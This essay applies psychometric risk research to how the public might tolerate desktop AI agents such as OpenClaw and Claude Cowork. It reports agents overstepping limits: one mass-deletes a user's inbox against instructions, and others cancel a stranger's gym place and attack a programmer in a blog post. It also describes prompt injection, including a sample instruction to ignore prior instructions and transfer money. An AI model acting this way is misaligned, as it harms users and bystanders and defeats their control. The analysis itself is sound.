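# What Psychometric Risk Research Predicts About Public Tolerance for Autonomous Computer Agents

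## Desktop AI agents and what it means to tolerate their risks

Psychometric risk research is the psychological study of how people judge dangers. Researchers ask people to rate hazards, such as nuclear power, motorcycles and pesticides, on qualities like how voluntary each one is, how much a person can control it, how many people it could kill at once and how new it is. The ratings help explain why people tolerate some risks and demand action against others that do no more harm.

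A desktop agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on a person's computer by itself, using files, programs, accounts and the web. If the psychometric findings hold for technologies in general, they should predict how people will judge these agents. But no published study appears to have had people rate desktop agents on the full set of classic scales. Any prediction therefore has to combine partial measurements of attitudes to agents with inferences from other hazards, which may not hold for agents.

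### OpenClaw and Claude Cowork

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. The developer Peter Steinberger created it, and it came out in November 2025, first as Clawdbot and then briefly as Moltbot. It has no AI model of its own, so the user connects it to an existing one, such as Claude or ChatGPT, which can then run commands and change files. The journalist Deni Ellis Béchard described a trial of it in Scientific American's *OpenClaw* early in 2026. He forwarded some voice memos to the agent because he needed them in writing. The agent downloaded and installed transcription software on its own initiative, then saved the text in a document on his desktop.

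The program has grown since then. OpenClaw's developers describe a simpler installation, a rebuilt browser app and shared sessions in which several people can work with the same agent in their post on version 2.0 from the end of August 2026. *OpenClaw open-source AI agent platform*, Foroudian's product description from 4 December 2026, also lists scheduled tasks, lasting memory and links to WhatsApp, Slack, Signal and Microsoft Teams.

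Claude Cowork is a commercial product from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *Release notes* date the preview for Mac users to January 2026 and the general release to April. In September the company began merging Cowork into the ordinary Claude chat, so that users no longer have to pick a mode before assigning a task. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains that new tasks run on the company's servers. They reach the user's computer through a desktop app, and only in folders the user has connected. Individual subscribers can also let Claude operate the screen itself, a feature called "computer use". *Anthropic Brings Claude Computer Use to Business Plans* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this feature reached business customers on 20 November 2026, switched off until the organisation's account owner turns it on.

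### One errand from start to finish

OpenClaw's developers give a domestic example in their post on version 2.0. A user's brother texts to ask which iPad the user bought for their father. Instead of looking for the receipt, the user tells the agent that the brother just texted and asks it to find the answer and send it to him.

The post leaves out the steps in between, but nearly all such agents work the same way. The software sends the language model the instruction and a list of tools, such as one that searches mail and one that sends a message. The model responds with a request to use a tool. The software carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose the next step. In this case, the agent would read the brother's message, search the mailbox, open the most likely emails, find the name of the iPad, write a reply and send it from the user's account.

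To find an answer in one line of one email, an agent needs permission to read the user's whole mailbox and text messages, and to write to other people in the user's name. Most tasks likewise give the agent much more access than they require. OpenClaw's security guide states that the assistant can run any command on the computer, read and write files, use network services and, if the user has linked WhatsApp, send messages to anyone. Krebs on Security (2026) observed that OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life.

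Cowork would handle the errand a little differently. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude first looks for a connector, which is a direct link to a service such as Gmail. If it can't use one, it works in a web browser. It uses the screen only as a last resort, clicking and typing as a person would and taking screenshots to find its way. Anthropic divides the agent's tools into read tools, which let it look at content, and write tools, which let it act, and considers the write tools riskier. The iPad errand needs both. Claude is also gaining access to more kinds of material. On 5 November 2026, Anthropic announced a trial feature that lets subscribers in the United States link their bank, loan and investment accounts to Claude.

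Some agents can start tasks without being asked. OpenClaw can do this based on what it has learned about the user's life and wishes. In October 2026, Anthropic opened a preview of Claude Duet, an app in which Claude is similarly proactive.

### What can go wrong

The most obvious harm is a mistake the agent makes without any attacker involved. It might find the receipt for the wrong iPad, or send the answer to another contact who shares the brother's first name. The user can fix some errors in a minute, but may be unable to undo a sent message, a completed purchase or a permanently deleted file. Krebs on Security retold the case of Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, whose OpenClaw agent began mass-deleting her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting.

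Data can also leak. An agent that works from screenshots takes in whatever is visible, which Anthropic warns can include other people's private information. OpenClaw stores session transcripts on disk, where any program with access to the files can read them. Careless installation makes the risk much greater. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems), found hundreds of OpenClaw servers that exposed their control page to the internet. A stranger could use such a page to collect the agent's credentials and months of private messages.

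Prompt injection is the harm most specific to this technology. An attacker writes instructions into something the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a document, and the model mistakes them for commands. This happens because the user's request and the attacker's instructions both reach the model as text, and it has no sure way to tell which it should obey. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of recent emails, one of which tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and transfer $1000 to an account. OpenClaw's developers called prompt injection "not solved" in the May 2026 version of their guide. They added that an agent is still vulnerable even if only its owner can message it, since any web page or attachment can contain the instructions.

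Simon Willison, a co-creator of the web framework Django, came up with the best-known rule for spotting the danger, the "lethal trifecta". A system is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Anthropic's test is whether the agent can both read material from sources the user doesn't trust and take actions that could compromise the user. The iPad errand meets both tests because the mailbox is private, strangers can send mail to it, and the agent has to write to somebody. An ordinary household request is therefore enough to expose a user to data theft, and removing that exposure would mean giving up much of what makes the agent useful.

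Technical defences reduce the risk of attack. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse malicious instructions, scans incoming content for them, and runs Claude's code in an isolated environment that it deletes after each session. This isolation protects the user's computer and network from that code, but Anthropic acknowledges that it does not limit what Claude reads or does through the user's linked accounts.

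### Permission prompts

A permission prompt pauses the software before an action until the user allows or refuses it. Anthropic lets users choose how often these prompts appear. Under "Manually approve", Claude waits for approval before each action. Under "Automatically approve", the default when Cowork runs in the Chrome side panel, Claude reviews each action for safety, blocks any it judges unsafe, and asks the user only when it needs to. Under "Skip all approvals", nothing checks the actions. Permanently deleting a file triggers a prompt under every setting.

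OpenClaw takes the opposite approach and, by default, lets its agent run commands on the user's machine without asking for approval. Its developers call this setting "YOLO mode" in their documentation and defend it as a deliberate choice for a single trusted owner. Sandboxing, which confines the agent's commands to an isolated part of the machine, was also optional in the May 2026 guide.

Asking an agent to be careful is a much weaker safeguard than an approval prompt. Yue's "confirm before acting" was an instruction to the model, which a model can fail to follow. OpenClaw's developers describe such guardrails as "soft guidance only". For firm limits, they point to approval prompts, sandboxing and tool restrictions, which the surrounding software enforces whatever the model does.

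Even real permission prompts don't cover every action. In computer use, Claude asks for permission once per application, not for each click, and a link it clicks in a permitted email program may open a browser that the user never approved. Anthropic advises users to watch for unexpected patterns rather than expect to check every command. This is sensible for a long job, but it means the user supervises the agent instead of deciding on each action, and may not be supervising at all when a scheduled task runs overnight.

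### Users, bystanders and regulators

The user installs the agent, grants it access and benefits from it. Anthropic also holds the user responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including purchases and sent messages. These roles are less clear at work, because an employer may decide to run an agent that an employee then has to work alongside.

A bystander is a person exposed to an agent's actions who did not choose to run it. The brother in the errand is one, because he asked a relative a question and got his answer from an agent, perhaps without knowing it. So is everyone whose messages and addresses are in the mailbox the agent searched. None of these people sees a permission prompt. Agents have already harmed a few bystanders. Willison (2026) records an OpenClaw agent that cancelled a gym customer's place on a waiting list, to its own user's advantage, and an agent that attacked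 a volunteer programmer in a blog post after he rejected its code.

A regulator is an official or public body with the power to set rules for agents, such as which actions must trigger a prompt or who pays for damage. Regulators decide for a whole population, most of whom don't use the agent and, as far as they know, aren't bystanders to it either.

Tolerating an agent means different things for users, bystanders, and citizens or regulators. Users tolerate it by using it. Bystanders tolerate it by putting up with other people's use, which might mean answering an agent's email instead of blocking the sender. Citizens and regulators tolerate it politically by accepting it without stricter rules. The same person can tolerate an agent in one of these senses but not another. Someone may run OpenClaw every day and still want a law that makes prompts the default, while a neighbour who would never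 install it may see no need for government intervention. Download figures are therefore weak evidence of whether bystanders mind or how anyone would vote.

### Perceived risk, acceptable risk and the evidence for each

Perceived risk is how risky people say an activity or technology is, as distinct from its measured rate of harm. Acceptable risk is the level at which people say the risk needs no further reduction, which is a stricter standard than "acceptable" implies in everyday speech. A person can use an agent daily, and so tolerate its risk as a user, while thinking its makers should make it much safer. By this definition, that person does not find the current risk acceptable.

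A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from behaviour, such as driving or installing an agent. An expressed preference is one that people state when asked, as in a questionnaire. Both are hard to interpret here. Leaving OpenClaw on its default setting is weak evidence that a user is willing to let software run commands unasked, because the user may never have looked at the setting. James Wilson, a technology editor whom Krebs on Security interviewed, thinks that many people simply start the program on their laptop without any of the isolation he would insist on. The behaviour of bystanders reveals even less, since they had no choice to make. A questionnaire can reach them, but many would be judging a short description of something they have never seen at work.

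Three positions on what makes a risk tolerable lead to different expectations about agents. Some researchers, following the engineer Chauncey Starr's work in 1969, infer what a society will tolerate from the dangers it already accepts. They would expect people who accept the harm from road traffic to accept a useful agent that does less harm. Psychometric researchers reply that the qualities of a risk matter more than its size, especially how much dread it inspires and how unknown it seems. On their account, people might resist a new technology that acts out of its owner's sight even if it seldom hurt anyone. Other critics disagree with both groups and expect judgments to depend on people's trust in the companies behind the agents, the benefit people see for themselves, and their moral view of letting a machine act in a person's name.

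## Judging new risks by the risks people already accept

Chauncey Starr was dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, when he published his 1969 article in *Science*. Engineers could estimate what it would cost to make a reactor or an aircraft safer, but they could not determine from those estimates how much safety was enough. Starr proposed to work that out from the risks Americans were already taking.

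There are good reasons to judge new risks by the ones people already accept. Someone who drives to work every morning is actually taking a risk, not just giving an opinion about it on a questionnaire. Real choices also make people weigh a risk against its benefits, which a survey question can leave out. Another reason is consistency, because a society that demands far more safety from one technology than from another with the same benefits will spend money preventing a few deaths when it could have prevented many.

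### Starr's method

Starr assumed that society arrives at a near-optimal balance of benefit and harm by trial and error. People take up a technology, some of them get hurt, and then engineers, legislators and users correct whatever seems worst. One of his examples was a city dweller who moves to the suburbs for the schools and the lower crime rate, but then drives more and runs a higher risk of a crash. If the traffic gets bad enough, this person may move back. After many such corrections, accident records should show roughly how much risk people will accept for the benefit they get. Starr also had to assume that these preferences last, since otherwise past accidents would be no guide to a new technology.

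He divided activities into voluntary and involuntary ones. In a voluntary activity, such as skiing or flying a private plane, people judge by their own values and can stop when they like. In an involuntary one, such as living with the electricity supply, a government agency or some other body decides how much risk everyone will run. He measured risk as deaths per person per hour of exposure. He measured benefit in dollars per person per year, using the average participant's spending for voluntary activities and the estimated contribution to a person's income for involuntary ones. Then he plotted risk against benefit to look for a pattern.

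Chauncey Starr reported that the risk people accepted grew roughly with the cube of the benefit. In mining, he found that accident rates rose with about the cube of the wage. He also reported that people accepted voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones.

Starr also noticed that more people took up driving and flying as each became safer. By the 1960s the risk of driving was only slightly below the average risk of dying from disease, which is about one death per million hours of life. Because so much of the population drove, he thought this level of risk probably reflected a real judgment by society about what the benefits were worth. This is the closest his work comes to the everyday claim that people "accept" cars.

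### The two rules applied to an agent

In symbols, R = kB³, where R is the highest risk people will accept, B is the benefit, and k is a constant that depends on whether the risk is voluntary. Doubling the benefit multiplies the tolerable risk by eight. For the same benefit, people will accept a voluntary risk about 1,000 times larger than an involuntary one.

Suppose the user in the iPad errand would accept an agent that did serious harm in one job out of 1,000. That starting figure is only an illustration, and the example uses only Starr's ratios because he counted deaths rather than botched errands.

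| Person | Benefit from the agent | Highest tolerable rate of serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| User | Original level | 1 in 1,000 |
| User, after an upgrade | Double | 8 in 1,000 |
| Bystander | Same as the user's original level | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Bystander | Half that level | 1 in 8,000,000 |
| Bystander | Ten times that level | 1 in 1,000 |

By Starr's findings, a bystander's limit for risk is about 1,000 times lower than a user's when both get the same benefit. Tolerable risk also rises with the cube of the benefit, so the brother who texted about the iPad would need ten times the user's benefit to tolerate the same rate of harm. In practice, bystanders are likely to get less from an agent than its user does, and some get nothing. At zero benefit the formula gives a tolerable risk of zero, which can't be literally right, since people put up with small risks from strangers' hobbies. But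 if Starr's findings hold, users' tolerance of an agent doesn't show that bystanders will tolerate it.

### Otway and Cohen's reanalysis

Other writers often cited Starr's ratios as if they were laws of behaviour. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, tried to reproduce the ratios from Starr's own data. Their work was part of a joint project of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis, a research centre in Austria.

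Otway and Cohen began with miners, whose wages pay mostly for the work and only in small part for the danger. In 1967, about $2 an hour of a coal miner's wage paid for what Otway and Cohen called basic services. When they subtracted that amount, risk rose in nearly a straight line with the rest of the wage, instead of with the cube of the wage.

The same figures can fit both descriptions. If a wage rises from $3.00 to $3.30, the total rises by 10 per cent, but the danger money, the part above $2, rises from $1.00 to $1.30, or 30 per cent. If the accident rate is also 30 per cent higher, it is proportional to the danger money and roughly proportional to the cube of the total wage, since 1.1 cubed is 1.33. Larger coal mines also generally paid more than small ones and had fewer accidents, the reverse of what we would expect from Starr's pattern. An earlier reanalysis that Otway and Cohen cite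 added other mining industries and more states, and it found no grounds for inferring any relationship.

In the best-fitting curve for Starr's voluntary activities, risk rose with the 1.8 power of benefit. His involuntary curve rested on only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had not estimated any benefit for natural hazards, so that point's position was arbitrary. Without it, the best fit to the other three had risk rising with about the sixth power of benefit. On these curves, doubling the benefit multiplies the tolerable risk by about 3.5 for voluntary activities and by 64 for involuntary ones. Starr's rule gives eight for both. The refitted curves also do not keep a constant 1,000-fold gap, because they rise at different rates and cross, so the ratio between them depends on the level of benefit.

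Starr's estimates of benefit were just as fragile. He put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much national income might fall without it. Otway and Cohen instead used the value that the utilities added to the economy and got about $100, though they didn't claim that either figure was correct. Under the cube rule, the tenfold difference between these two reasonable estimates means a thousandfold difference in tolerable risk, which is as large as the entire gap between voluntary and involuntary risks.

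Otway and Cohen acknowledged that Starr had attached caveats to his results and described them as "interesting points". They did not claim that their own exponents were better, because with so few points a single change moves the whole curve. They agreed that personal control and being able to avoid exposure seem to strongly influence what people accept. Starr was therefore probably right about the direction of both effects, that people take bigger risks when the benefits are bigger and also when the choice is theirs. The bystander's limit in the table should be lower than the user's, but we can't tell from these data whether it is lower by a factor of 1,000 or of five.

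The method is also hard to apply to agents because Starr counted only deaths. Otway and Cohen objected that physical danger doesn't always decide whether people accept a technology, and that people often take risks for social reasons such as prestige. An agent that deletes an inbox or forwards a private message causes no deaths, so its risk on Starr's scale is close to zero, and almost any agent would pass. A fair test would need a different measure, such as money lost or private messages exposed per hour of use, and records of the same measure for older technologies.

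### The argument that cars are riskier

Starr himself published an argument of this type about nuclear power. He estimated that conventional electricity caused about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station. He treated that number as the balance society had struck between the costs and benefits of power, and used it as a criterion for nuclear plants. With cars as the familiar danger and desktop agents as the new one, a full version of the argument has these steps:

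1. People accept cars, although cars kill and injure many people.
2. Desktop agents do less harm than cars.
3. Desktop agents bring benefits comparable to those of cars.
4. People run the risks of agents as willingly as they run the risks of cars.
5. People who accept one risk should also accept a smaller one that brings similar benefits on similar terms.
6. Desktop agents are therefore acceptable.

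Comparing an agent's risk with a car's needs to account for the benefit of each and whether people take the risk willingly. In conversation, people easily leave these out and say only that "cars are worse, and we accept those". If tolerable risk depends on benefit, as Starr found, doing less harm than a car is not enough to make an agent acceptable. Under his cube rule, tolerable risk rises with the cube of benefit, so an agent with half the benefit of a car could carry only an eighth of its risk.

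If the risk people tolerate depends partly on whether they chose it, comparisons between new and accepted risks have to match people in similar positions. An agent's user resembles a driver, and a bystander resembles a pedestrian whom someone else's car might hit. Comparing the harm an agent does to a bystander with the risk drivers accept for themselves would therefore be a mistake.

Cars are hard to classify as a voluntary or involuntary risk. Starr remarked that driving had started as a voluntary sport and become an essential utility in the United States, and he put motor vehicles on his involuntary curve. If driving is involuntary, its present level of risk already meets the stricter standard, and a safer technology with similar benefits ought to be tolerable even to people who never chose it. But if driving is voluntary, the comparison doesn't show what bystanders would tolerate. The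 first premise is also open to doubt, since people may put up with cars without being satisfied with their safety. A later section tests it against survey evidence.

The premise that agents do less harm depends on which agents one means. In a short comment, *Note on Starr's analysis*, the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg raised this problem for technologies in general. He asked where to draw the limits of an activity whose cost and risk vary widely, and whether to group all knives together or sort them by length and sharpness. The term "desktop agents" covers both OpenClaw running commands unasked on a laptop full of family accounts and Claude Cowork waiting for approval before each action in a single folder. An average over both would make the OpenClaw installation look safer than it is.

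### The argument from adoption

A more direct argument than the comparison with cars is based on people who already use agents. Private users of OpenClaw chose to install it and could have kept searching their mailboxes themselves. Economists would expect someone who understands a risky activity to do more of it only while the added benefit exceeds the expected harm from accidents. Someone who has used an agent for months, has seen it make mistakes and still gives it access to their mailbox provides better evidence of tolerance than a questionnaire answer does. If there are many such people, then many users evidently find the benefit worth the risk as they understand it.

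The strength of this evidence depends on what one counts. Download counts include everyone who tried the program once and gave up. Counts of active users are better, but they combine people who connected one folder with people who gave the agent access to everything. The most informative figures would be how many people let an agent use their mail, bank account or screen, and how many leave that access in place after something has gone wrong.

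Usage can also grow without users deciding to adopt an agent. Now that Anthropic is merging Cowork into the ordinary Claude chat, a person may start using an agent without having chosen one over a chatbot. In a company, one account owner can make computer use available to colleagues who had no part in the decision. Any rise in usage after changes like these would partly reflect product design.

Early users of computer agents may be unusual. Lederberg listed "thrill values" among the problems with Starr's analysis, meaning that for some people the danger is part of the attraction. Some people who ran OpenClaw in its first months presumably enjoyed finding out what it would do, so their tolerance is a poor guide to the reactions of people who only want an agent to do a chore, such as finding the receipt for an iPad.

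Even a perfect measure of use would not show what people will tolerate politically. An essay in The American Prospect describes people who want strict environmental laws but don't visit public parks, and who support protecting endangered species but give nothing to environmental groups. Some economists dismiss such preferences because voters, unlike shoppers, don't face the full cost of what they ask for. The essay calls this explanation far too crude, since people may use politics to pursue their highest or most altruistic aims. The economists do have a point, because a person who votes for mandatory permission prompts may not have thought about the time they take. But legislators still have to deal with that person's vote, whatever the person does as a customer.

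### Uninformed choices and missing alternatives

A choice reveals a preference only if the person knows roughly what they are choosing. Accident records show how dangerous an activity was, but as Otway and Cohen pointed out, they don't show how dangerous people thought it was, and people act on what they think. Lederberg had the same worry about what people know. A user who has never heard of prompt injection has not accepted that risk by installing an agent. Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw servers open to the internet, and their owners probably hadn't weighed the danger of that exposure and accepted it either.

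Starr's defenders can reply that his method requires people to learn from what happens to them and to others, and to change their habits accordingly, but not to be well informed. This is a fair answer for cars, because drivers have had more than a century of highly visible crashes to learn from. OpenClaw users have had much less time to learn, because it has been available for only about a year.

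Continued use is reasonable evidence that people tolerate an agent's visible mistakes, but poor evidence that they tolerate data theft. Someone whose agent deletes their inbox finds out quickly and can take away its access. If a password is stolen, the user may not notice for months and may never trace the theft to the agent, so they have no reason to stop using it. The evidence may also soon be out of date. Otway and Cohen warned that people with better information may choose differently even if nothing else has changed, and one well-publicised theft could quickly provide that information.

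The other worry is that people may accept a risk because they have no better option, or for reasons unrelated to safety. Starr had shown that more Americans drove as driving became safer. Otway and Cohen noted that while participation in car travel grew about sevenfold, inflation-adjusted disposable income per person grew about fourfold. Perhaps people drove more because they could afford a car. Otway and Cohen did not claim to have proved this, and Starr had not claimed that safety caused the growth, but either explanation fits the data.

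A constrained choice still shows a preference, but only among the available options. Someone who drives to work because there is no bus prefers the risk of driving to losing the job, which shows only that they find driving better than unemployment. Fischhoff (1994) makes the general point in *Acceptable Risk* that people choose between courses of action that carry risks, rather than accepting or rejecting risks in isolation. How much risk a person accepts therefore depends on the alternatives and their drawbacks. The same driver may take an extra risk to pass a slow car, and on another night may delay the trip home until well after the bars have closed to avoid drunk drivers.

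People's use of agents at home is better evidence of which risks they willingly accept than their driving is. They could, for example, find a receipt in their mailbox themselves in a few minutes, so hardly anything forces them to use an agent. That could change if employers, banks and shops come to assume that everyone has an agent, much as many American suburbs are built on the assumption that everyone has a car.

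### From "accepted" to "acceptable"

Even if users of agents are well informed and have good alternatives, their choice shows only what they accept for themselves. Baruch Fischhoff, a Carnegie Mellon psychologist who helped run the 1978 questionnaire study that tested Starr's conclusions, thought it might be best to avoid the phrase "acceptable level of risk" because people lose sight of the decision behind it and begin to treat the level as acceptable anywhere. He noted that Britain's Health and Safety Executive used the word "tolerable" for risks that people accept until a better trade-off comes along. Much of the current use of agents may reflect this provisional tolerance.

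In the 1980s, after a court case about vinyl chloride, an industrial chemical, the US Environmental Protection Agency surveyed the health risks Americans face and the standards various institutions applied to them. It could not identify a fixed level of risk that was acceptable in every case. It listed other factors that might matter, including whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether anyone compensates them for it, whether the damage is reversible, and what the alternatives are. An agent could do well on one of these factors and badly on another. For instance, its user takes on the risk voluntarily but cannot take back a message the agent has sent.

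Fischhoff proposed a different standard, under which a technology is acceptable if its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. This is much stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which requires only that total gains exceed total losses. The usual justification for cost-benefit analysis is that the winners could compensate the losers out of their gains, but nobody requires them to.

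An OpenClaw agent cancelled another gym customer's place on a waiting list. If its user wanted the class more than the other customer did, the total benefit may have gone up, and a cost-benefit analyst could call that an improvement. The agent still fails Fischhoff's standard, because the other customer lost a place and got nothing in return. Fischhoff similarly contrasted a factory worker who lives by the plant gate for the cheap housing and short commute with a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived next door. A rule based only on the level of exposure treats the two alike.

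Read literally, this standard would let one unlucky bystander veto a technology that helps millions. Fischhoff expected some compromises to keep it workable, and he allowed compensation in forms other than money, such as peace of mind or a reduction in some other risk. An agent's maker might, for example, offer bystanders a way to opt out or a fund that pays for damage.

A defender of Starr could object that Fischhoff's standard is hard to apply, whereas accident records and user counts already exist. Fischhoff conceded that finding out what trade-offs people would really accept takes long interviews, and that nobody can interview everyone about every technology. But he did not think officials could rely instead on experts' impressions of what the public wants, since the experts disagree with one another about that. He argued that someone has to at least ask a sample of the public which trade-offs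 they would accept, in a way that lets them understand the risks and benefits.

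## What people mean by risk: the psychometric studies

In 1978 Fischhoff and four colleagues, Slovic, Lichtenstein, Read and Combs, published *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, which tried to answer Starr's question with a questionnaire instead of accident records. The 76 participants were members of a civic organisation, the League of Women Voters in Oregon, and their husbands. They judged 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, food colouring, surgery, handguns and nuclear power. The study began what is known as the psychometric paradigm. Unlike Starr's method, a questionnaire can cover a technology too new to have an accident record.

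The researchers warned participants that the task was difficult, perhaps impossible, and told them to treat it like a vote on nuclear power, handguns or highway safety. The answers are therefore better evidence of what people would tolerate politically than of what they would use themselves or accept from a neighbour.

### From perceived risk to acceptable risk

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the study with nearly the same instructions. One group judged only risks and the other only benefits. The risk group considered everyone who might die because of an activity, so the risk of electricity included the risk to coal miners. The benefit group counted jobs, money, enjoyment and contributions to health, and ignored the dangers.

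Participants sorted the 30 items from least to most risky, gave the least risky item a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion. A score of 20 meant twice as risky as that item. The scores only compare hazards on the same list, so a 50 in one study doesn't mean the same as a 50 in another.

Both groups then judged whether each activity was too risky, acceptable as it was, or safe enough that it could be riskier. The instructions defined an acceptable level as one at which more safety would not be worth the cost or the restrictions. Participants were told that society should take serious action, such as passing a law, if the risk was above that level. Anyone who answered "too risky" also had to say how many times safer the activity would need to be.

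That number is the risk adjustment factor. It is 1 when the present risk is acceptable and falls below 1 when the activity could be riskier. For example, if someone would accept twice the present risk, the factor is one half. The researchers used it to calculate the acceptable level of risk:

acceptable risk = perceived risk ÷ risk adjustment factor

Suppose people gave a desktop agent a risk score of 30 and said it had to become three times safer. Their acceptable level would be 30 ÷ 3, or 10. If they said instead that it could be twice as risky, their acceptable level would be 30 ÷ 0.5, or 60. The perceived risk is the same in both cases, but people want the agent made safer only in the first.

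The researchers averaged the factors with a geometric mean, which limits the effect of extreme answers. If two people answer 1 and a third answers 1,000, the ordinary average is 334 but the geometric mean is 10.

In 1978, participants called the risk too high in half of their judgments and acceptable in 40 per cent. They also saw no systematic relationship between the risks and benefits of the 30 activities. If society had balanced risk against benefit as Starr assumed, the riskier activities should have been the more beneficial ones.

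The relationship did appear when the researchers used acceptable risk instead of current risk. Acceptable risk had a correlation with perceived benefit of 0.42 in the group that had judged risks and 0.31 in the group that had judged benefits. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.) These correlations are weak to moderate, but they suggest that participants shared Starr's principle that bigger benefits justify bigger risks. They didn't think society had followed it. In a later review, *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein concluded that people are dissatisfied with the balance that markets and regulators have struck between risk and benefit.

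### The nine scales

In the last part of the questionnaire, participants rated every activity from 1 to 7 on nine qualities that might explain why some risks bother people more than others. The table gives the average ratings for bicycles and nuclear power from Fox-Glassman and Weber's version.

| Quality | 1 means | 7 means | Bicycles | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | Voluntary | Involuntary | 1.8 | 5.1 |
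| Timing of harm | Immediate | Delayed | 3.1 | 4.4 |
| Knowledge among those exposed | Known precisely | Not known | 2.2 | 3.6 |
| Knowledge in science | Known precisely | Not known | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Control | Uncontrollable | Controllable | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Newness | New | Old | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Deaths at one time | One by one | Large numbers | 2.3 | 6.0 |
| Dread | Can think about it calmly | Great dread | 1.6 | 5.3 |
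| Severity | Certain not to be fatal | Certain to be fatal | 3.4 | 5.7 |

The two hazards differ little in how well science understands them but much more in dread, control and the number of people who could die at once. A death count would miss most of these differences.

Several of these scales would need new wording for desktop agents because they refer to death or serious injury, and the instructions for perceived risk refer to dying. An agent that forwards a private message would score near the bottom on severity, however upset its user was. A researcher could instead ask how likely a mistake is to cause lasting damage, but the answers would not be strictly comparable with the older ratings for bicycles and nuclear power.

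### How factor analysis works

The nine ratings overlap. Slovic and colleagues point out that hazards that people rate as voluntary also tend to get high ratings for being controllable and well known. Factor analysis is a statistical method that replaces many overlapping scales with a few combined scores, called factors.

In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, for example, ratings of voluntariness and control had a correlation of −0.80. The sign is negative only because a 7 meant "involuntary" on one scale and "controllable" on the other. If you know how voluntary a hazard seems, you can make a good guess at how controllable it seems. A single score that combines both scales keeps (1 + 0.80) ÷ 2, or 90 per cent, of their total variance, which is a measure of how much the ratings differ from hazard to hazard. If the scales were uncorrelated, a single score could keep only half.

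Researchers use a computer to find the weighted sum of ratings on the nine scales that captures as much of the variance as possible. They then find a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains. They keep going until another such sum, called a factor, would add little. In the 2013 data, two factors captured 84 per cent of the variance and a third would have added only 6 per cent.

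A scale's loading on a factor is the correlation between the two, and its square is the share of the scale's variance that the factor explains. In 2013, the dread scale had a loading of 0.90 on one factor, so that factor explained 81 per cent of the variance in dread between hazards. Catastrophic potential and lack of control also loaded strongly on this factor, which researchers call dread risk. The other factor, called unknown risk, mainly combined newness, delayed harm and poor knowledge of the danger.

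Researchers choose the names for the factors in their data, and a shared name can hide differences between studies. In the 1978 study, the factor later called "dread risk" mostly reflected how likely a mishap was to be fatal. The dread scale itself was split between the two factors, and lack of control belonged mainly with unknown risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber found a version that resembles the one in later work by Slovic and his colleagues, but caution that neither their own sample nor the original was large enough to compare the factors formally.

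The results also depend on which qualities the researchers ask about. Slovic and colleagues describe how Johnson and Tversky asked people to compare hazards directly, without giving them scales. People judged homicide to be similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the usual scales were very different from theirs. In another study, Earle and Lindell let people describe the dangers of industrial plants in their own words. Nobody mentioned future generations, though people do express that worry when a questionnaire asks about it.

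Johnson and Tversky suggested that people judge new risks partly by what they resemble, which could matter a great deal for something as new as a desktop agent. After someone poisoned Tylenol capsules, for example, people seemed to become afraid of other over-the-counter drugs but not of foods that would have been just as easy to tamper with. People might compare an agent to a computer virus, an unreliable assistant or a stranger in the house, and could react differently depending on the comparison. The nine scales would not show which comparison they were making.

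### The map of 81 hazards

Slovic's 1987 article in *Science*, "Perception of Risk", made the two factors widely known. It presented a map of 81 hazards based on ratings of 18 characteristics, twice as many as in 1978. The additions included whether a risk threatens future generations, whether it falls fairly on different people and whether it is easy to reduce. Dread risk ran along one axis and unknown risk along the other. Slovic and colleagues give examples from each part of the map:

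| | Low dread | High dread |
|---|---|---|
| Poorly known | Microwave ovens, contraceptives, water chlorination, antibiotics | Nuclear reactors, radioactive waste, DNA technology, orbiting satellites |
| Well known | Power mowers, bicycles, cars, recreational boating | Coal mining, nerve gas, dams, commercial aviation |

Dread risk was the better predictor of people's attitudes. The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier people thought the hazard was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the more they favoured strict regulation. A hazard's place on the map also predicted how strongly people would see a small accident as a warning of worse to come.

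The psychometric researchers' best reply to Starr is that cars and nuclear reactors are far apart on the map, and people wanted them treated differently even though cars killed many more people. On this view, arguing that agents do less harm than cars leaves out most of what people respond to.

Slovic and colleagues report that the factors also changed little when the list of hazards split nuclear power into uranium mining, waste transport, reactor accidents and other parts. They were less sure that the same factors would appear within one narrow category, such as different kinds of railway accident. The same uncertainty would apply to a comparison of agent tasks, such as summarising a document, paying a bill and deleting files.

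We can still only guess where desktop agents belong on this map. They would probably score high on unknown risk, because they are new and data theft is hard to notice. Their dread score is harder to guess. Losing a receipt is far less serious than a reactor accident, and few of an agent's mistakes could kill anyone, so they may score low. But some people may associate agents with wider fears about AI, or dread software acting in their name while they sleep. If dread matters most, how much people dread these agents would affect the demand for regulation more than the agents' newness would.

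### Why lay people and experts disagreed

People may fear nuclear power because they don't know how many deaths each technology causes. The same researchers tested this explanation in *Rating the Risks* (1979). They gave the list of 30 activities to League members, college students, members of a business and professional club, and a group of risk experts. Then they collected the best available estimates of annual deaths, which existed for 25 of the activities.

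The experts' ratings followed the death estimates so closely that the experts seemed to treat "risk" as another word for annual deaths. The lay groups' ratings were only moderately related to the same estimates. League members and students ranked nuclear power first, while the experts ranked it 20th. League members ranked X-rays 22nd, but the experts ranked them seventh.

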